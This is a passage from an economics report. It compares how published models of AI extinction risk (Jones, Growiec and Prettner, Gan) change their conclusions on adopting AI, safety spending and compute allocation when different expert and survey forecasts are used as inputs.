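| Jones, use of AI | 1% or 2% a year | Made up for illustration | 1% or 2%, while AI runs |
| Jones, spending on safety | 1%, once | Round number below the survey medians | 0.1%, for ten years |
| Growiec and Prettner, price of avoiding doom | 10% at takeover and 10% after 50 years | Their own illustration | None, because the danger falls on two dates |
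| Gan, main scenario | 75% over 18 months | AI Futures Project's worked example | 92%, for 18 months |
| Gan, lower risk | 25% over 18 months | Samotsvety's forecast to 2100 | 19%, for 18 months |

The highest of these rates is more than 900 times the lowest, partly because they apply under different conditions. Stern's rate applies every year, whatever happens with AI, while Gan's applies only during a takeoff at full speed. But even the rates for the use of advanced AI range from 1% to 92% a year.

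### The paradox of doom

A constant hazard works like a discount rate, so a higher one lowers the value of future benefits, including those of safety research. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner conclude that a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing extinction.

If living standards are constant, the value of the future, measured in years of today's welfare, is 1 / (ρ + m), where ρ is the discount rate and m is the annual hazard. At a discount rate of 1%, lowering the hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% a year raises the value of the future from 83.3 to 90.9 years, a gain of 7.6 years. Lowering it from 5% to 4.9% raises the value from 16.7 to 16.9 years, a gain of only 0.3 years, because in the more dangerous world the people whom the research saves this year will probably die in a later year.

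The result depends on how safety research reduces the hazard. If it removes a fixed share, as in Jones's spending model and Gan's, it removes more when the hazard is larger. Halving a hazard of 5% adds 11.9 years, while halving one of 0.2% adds 7.6. The paradox partly remains, because a small percentage cut is most valuable when the hazard equals the discount rate, here 1% a year, and becomes less valuable as the hazard rises above that.

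If a risk is one-off and followed by safety, the value of reducing it by a given amount does not depend on how high it is. If the future is worth 100 years once the danger has passed, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth one year, whether the risk was 50% or 5%. Under a permanent annual risk, the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, so an economist who turns a forecast into a permanent annual rate builds in a reason to spend less on safety as the danger grows. The tournament's AI experts expected little added risk in the 22nd century, which fits a one-off risk better.

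Most survey-based rates have little effect on the value of future benefits. A hazard of 0.05% a year reduces the value of a benefit 50 years away by 2.5%, while Jones's 1% a year reduces it by 39%.

Growiec and Prettner object to adding people's ordinary risk of death to the extinction hazard, as Jones does. People can partly offset their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction ends the family line too. On their view, people may reasonably accept a 1% annual risk of their own death and still refuse a 1% annual risk of everyone's. If so, economists who estimate the harm of extinction risk from the wages people accept for dangerous jobs will probably underestimate it.

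## How the choice of source changes the answer

When a modeller replaces the published risk values with forecasts, the choice of forecast reverses some conclusions but not others. Five forecasts span most of the range that economists cite. Two are the 2022 tournament's medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. The other three come from AI Impacts' surveys and have no deadline: the medians of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and the 2023 mean of 16.2%.

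### Running AI under an annual risk

In the model where AI brings a yearly risk, Jones's planner runs the AI until v(c), which is how many years of consumption, c, a year of life is worth, has risen to the growth rate, g, divided by the hazard, δ:

v(c) = g / δ

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the planner stops when v(c) has risen from today's 6 to 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A γ of 1 is logarithmic utility. Jones reports these results:

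| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI at a 1% hazard | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at a 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

If today's consumption counts as 1, v(c) at γ = 2 is 7c − 1. Setting this equal to g / δ gives the level of consumption at which the planner stops:

c* = (g / δ + 1) / 7

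The AI researchers' median of 5%, spread over a century, is a hazard of 0.051% a year. That makes g / δ about 195 and c* about 28, a level that 10% growth reaches in 33 years. If the researchers meant 5% within a decade, the planner stops after 11 years, when consumption has not quite tripled. The same formula gives these results for the other forecasts:

| Forecast | Years of AI if the risk is spread to 2100 or over a century | Years of AI if all the risk falls within ten years |
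|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, superforecasters | 57 | 36 |
| 3%, AI experts | 36 | 16 |
| 5%, survey median, 2023 | 33 | 11 |
| 10%, survey median, 2024 | 26 | 4 |
| 16.2%, survey mean, 2023 | 21 | 0 |

Replacing the superforecasters' forecast with the 2023 survey median shortens the use of AI by 24 years. Treating that median as the risk over ten years instead of a century shortens it by another 22 years. So the time horizon, which the survey's general question didn't specify, matters about as much as the choice between the two groups.

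Whether the planner starts doesn't depend on γ, because Jones sets the value of a year of life today at 6 for every γ. With 10% growth, the planner starts if the hazard is below 10% / 6, or 1.67% a year, which is equivalent to a risk of 15.4% over a decade or 81% over a century. Of the five forecasts, only the survey mean exceeds this limit, and only if all the danger falls within ten years. At Marcus Williams's 70% within three years, a hazard of 40% a year, the planner would start only if AI raised consumption by more than 240% a year.

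The highest hazard the planner would accept at the start depends on growth. If AI raised growth to only 3% a year, that limit would be 0.5% a year, and the 5% median over a decade, which is 0.51% a year, would be just too high. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to take the gamble. At γ = 2, someone with half of average US consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption. With 10% growth, they would accept a hazard of up to 4% a year, which is high enough to include even the survey mean over a decade.

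At γ = 2, the planner never accepts a total risk above about 5.4%, whichever forecast is used, because a higher hazard makes the planner stop sooner. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, and under it lower forecasts lead the planner to accept more total risk. With the superforecasters' hazard, the planner would run the AI for about 20,000 years and accept a 63% chance of extinction over that time. No superforecaster expects 20,000 years of 10% growth, so putting a low forecast into the logarithmic version gives a meaningless answer.

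### A single risk at adoption

In Jones's one-off model the planner can't stop early, so it compares the whole future with AI to the whole future without it. At γ = 2, a person's welfare in a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never go above 7. Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half of which is the ordinary risk of death. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and the future is worth

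7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

years of today's consumption. With AI and 10% growth it is worth

7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The planner adopts AI if 341.7 multiplied by the chance of survival is more than 325, so the cutoff risk is 4.9%. The cutoff is low because people who are already well off gain little welfare from becoming much richer. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would raise the value of the future only to 350 and the cutoff only to 7.1%.

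Jones also considered an AI that halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His cutoffs are:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

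The researchers' 5% median is just above the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth. If growth were 10.7%, the cutoff would be 5% and the planner would be indifferent. Because respondents tended to give round numbers, we can't tell from the survey which side of the cutoff they are on. If half of the 5% is treated as disempowerment, with half the welfare loss of extinction, the extinction-equivalent risk falls to 3.75% and the planner adopts AI.

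A forecast's conditions can also change which side of the cutoff it falls on. At γ = 2, the 3% unconditional estimate from the tournament's AI experts is below the cutoff, but their 6% estimate, which assumes AGI arrives by 2070, is above it. The conditional estimate is closer to the input required for an adoption model. The superforecasters' 1% estimate on the same assumption is below the cutoff even at γ = 3.

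The 2026 panel's forecast for rapid progress is equivalent to an extinction risk of roughly 1.8% to 2.5%, a range that includes the 1.9% cutoff at γ = 3.

Longer lives change the decision far more than extra consumption does, because extra consumption quickly loses its value and extra years of life do not. Even gains well short of doubling life expectancy matter. At γ = 2, his formula gives a cutoff of 10% if AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 112 years, and 16.2% if AI raises it to about 130. A planner who expected 30 extra years of life could therefore use any of the five forecasts and still adopt AI. In this model, the estimate of how much AI would reduce mortality can matter more than the estimate of the risk, although economists have spent much more effort on the risk.

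Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the planner's cutoff. When Jones did this in the case of infinite consumption, the cutoff at γ = 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. If AI also halved the death rate, the cutoff rose to 91%. The population would then grow faster forever and the planner would hardly discount the extra people, so the future with AI would be worth about eleven times as much as the future without it. All five forecasts are far below 91%, and the 75% in Gan's main scenario is also below it.

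### A planner who refuses every forecast

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion from a similar one-off model. In their preferred case, γ (which they call θ) is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and an AI takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper has 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion confirm 0.28%.) Even the superforecasters' 0.38% exceeds that limit. This comparison favors AI, because the model begins at the takeover, and the paper's own illustration implies that the superforecasters' risk after a takeover is 19%.

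With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a 45% risk. At γ = 2, it accepts a risk of about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9% at the same γ.

The two papers differ mainly in the value they assume for life. Jones sets a year of life at six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and assign zero welfare to someone at that minimum. Their published results follow if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. They appear to have used annual consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, and someone who values life that highly has almost nothing to gain from getting richer.

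If a year of life were worth six years' consumption in the paper's model, and nothing else changed, the cutoff would be about 16%. The planner would then adopt AI under four of the five forecasts and narrowly reject it under the survey mean. This cutoff is 57 times the paper's 0.28%, while the highest of the five forecasts is 43 times the lowest. The result of comparing a forecast with the 0.28% cutoff therefore depends more on the paper's unit of consumption than on which forecast is used.

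The form of the risk also matters for this planner. In the version where the hazard levels off, the planner adopts AI if the maximum hazard is no more than 0.0088% a year. Today's consumption is already so high on the model's scale that the hazard starts at about 90% of that maximum, so it is nearly constant. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly to 2100, is 0.0049% a year, which is low enough, but the AI experts' 0.039% a year is too high. The planner therefore adopts AI when the superforecasters' estimate is treated as a hazard, but refuses it when the same estimate is treated as a one-off risk.

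The timing of extinction can matter more than its probability. In the preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's safety-spending model starts from the value of a life, about $10 million in US policy. At that value, someone would pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. Removing the superforecasters' 0.38% risk would be worth $38,000, and removing the survey's 5% risk would be worth $500,000. How much society should spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it is best to spend 8.3% of GDP a year for ten years if the risk is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%,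 and 23.2% if it is 2%. If the risk is only 0.1%, it is best to spend nothing, because even the first dollar removes too little risk to be worth spending.

In his equations, the planner spends nothing unless the risk over the coming decade exceeds about 0.24%. If all of the superforecasters' 0.38% falls within that decade, the planner spends 5.3% of GDP. If it is spread evenly to 2100, the risk in a decade is 0.05%, and the planner spends nothing. The superforecasters' own medians for separate dates imply at most about 0.07% in any decade.

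A planner who cares about later generations can reach a different answer with the same forecast. Jones tried giving weight to one future generation as large as today's, whose members each have twice as much remaining life to lose as the average person now. This raised the best spending at a 1% risk from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and it would lower the risk below which the best spending is zero to about 0.06%. With two such generations, the planner would spend about 3% of GDP even at the superforecasters' risk of 0.05% per decade.

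Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters. When the risk varied between 0% and 2%, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. When it varied between 0% and 10%, optimal spending averaged 20.7% and was zero in 13% of the runs. A fivefold increase in average risk raised average spending only about 2.6-fold, because each further dollar removes less risk and costs more in lost consumption. Assumptions about effectiveness mattered about as much. When the share of the risk that money can remove fell from 50% to 20%, optimal spending at a 1% risk fell from 15.8% to 5.9%.

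These spending levels are hard to reconcile with the dollar figures. At a 1% risk, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It reduces the risk to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. Counting all ten years would raise the minimum risk that justifies any spending tenfold, to about 2.4%. Jones's 1% would then justify no spending under his baseline assumptions. A 5% risk within the decade would justify spending 8.3% of GDP, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify none, however the modeller spreads it over time. The case for spending would then depend much more on whose forecast is right.

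Growiec and Prettner ask instead what a planner would pay to remove the risk entirely. They use logarithmic utility for this, because their more risk-averse planners would give up nearly everything or not build the AI at all. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption, every year, for ever. In their formula, the share of consumption that the planner gives up for a risk p is about

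1 − exp(−20.8p)

For 0.38% this is 7.6% of consumption a year, and for 0.05% it is 1%. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, a tiny fraction of 1% of consumption. Their conclusion that the world spends too little therefore holds for all five forecasts, but it assumes that money can remove all of the risk. In Jones's model, where money can remove at most half of the risk and each dollar achieves less than the one before, the optimal spending can be zero when the forecast is low.

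### Who should give up computing power

Gan asks a question whose answer doesn't depend on the level of risk. An AI company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. If a regulator wants more safety research, the company can take the computing power from customers, who then lose services now, or from capability research. The second option delays better models. It also delays the point at which the company finishes its most advanced model and can give customers the computing power that research no longer needs.

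Gan finds that taking computing power from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of the computing power after the takeoff. Below that share, capability research is the better source. This threshold applies when the regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff. If customers can use all the computing power that becomes free, they would receive 95%, so they should be the source. If they can't use more than the 45% they start with, capability research should slow down instead.

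In the main scenario, taking computing power from customers, mostly early in the takeoff, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan also tried starting risks of 10% and 5%, which fell to 5.3% and 2.6%. The funding threshold was 63.5% in every case.

The threshold stays the same because Gan changes the hazard by the same factor at every moment. Safety research removes about 49% of the cumulative hazard, which falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the main scenario and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the 25% case. Taking computing power from capability research also removes a fixed share of the hazard, so the level of risk cancels out when the two are compared.

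This result holds only if forecasters disagree about nothing but the level of risk. A forecaster may also give a high estimate because they think safety research achieves little. If safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the threshold falls to 38%, and the computing power should come from customers even if they can't use any more of it after the takeoff. If capability research uses 65% of the computing power instead of 50%, the threshold rises to 97%, and capability research is the better source however much customers can use.

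The threshold also doesn't show whether the extra safety research is worth the loss to customers, which equals about two months of average services in every case. In the main scenario, the research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 24 percentage points. The same proportional cut to the superforecasters' 0.38% would lower it by less than 0.2 points. Gan fixes the loss to customers in advance, but a regulator who had to choose it would still need a forecast.

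### When the source matters more than the other assumptions

The next table applies all of these models to the five forecasts. Only the 87.5% and Gan's 2.6% and 5.3% are the papers' own results. The other cells apply the papers' equations to forecasts not originally used with them. The annual-risk model spreads the risk over the years to 2100 or over a century. The safety-spending model places all of the risk within the next ten years, and the figure in brackets counts the cost of spending for all ten years.

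| Forecast | Jones, annual risk, γ = 2: consumption when AI stops | Jones, one-off risk, γ = 2 | Growiec and Prettner, one-off risk, γ = 1.5 | Jones: yearly safety spending, share of GDP | Growiec and Prettner: consumption given up to remove the risk | Gan: risk after extra safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 293-fold | Adopt | Refuse | 5.3% (0%) | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 37-fold | Adopt | Refuse | 27% (2.7%) | 46% | 1.6% |
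| 5% | 28-fold | Refuse, narrowly | Refuse | 33% (8.3%) | 65% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 14-fold | Refuse | Refuse | 40% (16%) | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| 16.2% | 8-fold | Refuse | Refuse | 44% (21%) | 97% | 8.7% |

At γ = 2, whether Jones's planner adopts AI depends on whether the risk estimate comes from superforecasters or AI researchers. At γ = 3, it depends on whether the estimate comes from superforecasters or AI experts. An economist who is confident that γ is at least 2, and that AI will not lengthen lives much, should therefore put effort into the forecast. This is an ordinary position, since most of the estimates Growiec and Prettner cite put γ above 1.

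Risk aversion matters more than the source when the estimate is between 5% and 35%. That range includes all three survey figures, the 20% from the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration, and Samotsvety's 25% for a takeover. At each of these figures, the planner adopts AI if utility is nearly logarithmic and refuses if γ = 2. Using 5% instead of 16.2% changes nothing except at the very edge of the range.

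Mortality gains can make both questions unimportant. If AI halves the death rate, Jones's planner adopts it at γ = 1, 2 or 3 on any forecast of catastrophe risk up to 26.5%. That gain is not always enough to justify adoption on the most pessimistic forecasts. Geoffrey Irving's 50% is above the cutoff at γ = 2 and γ = 3, and below it only when utility is nearly logarithmic. But if the planner gives much more weight to the distant future, halving the death rate outweighs even a 50% risk.
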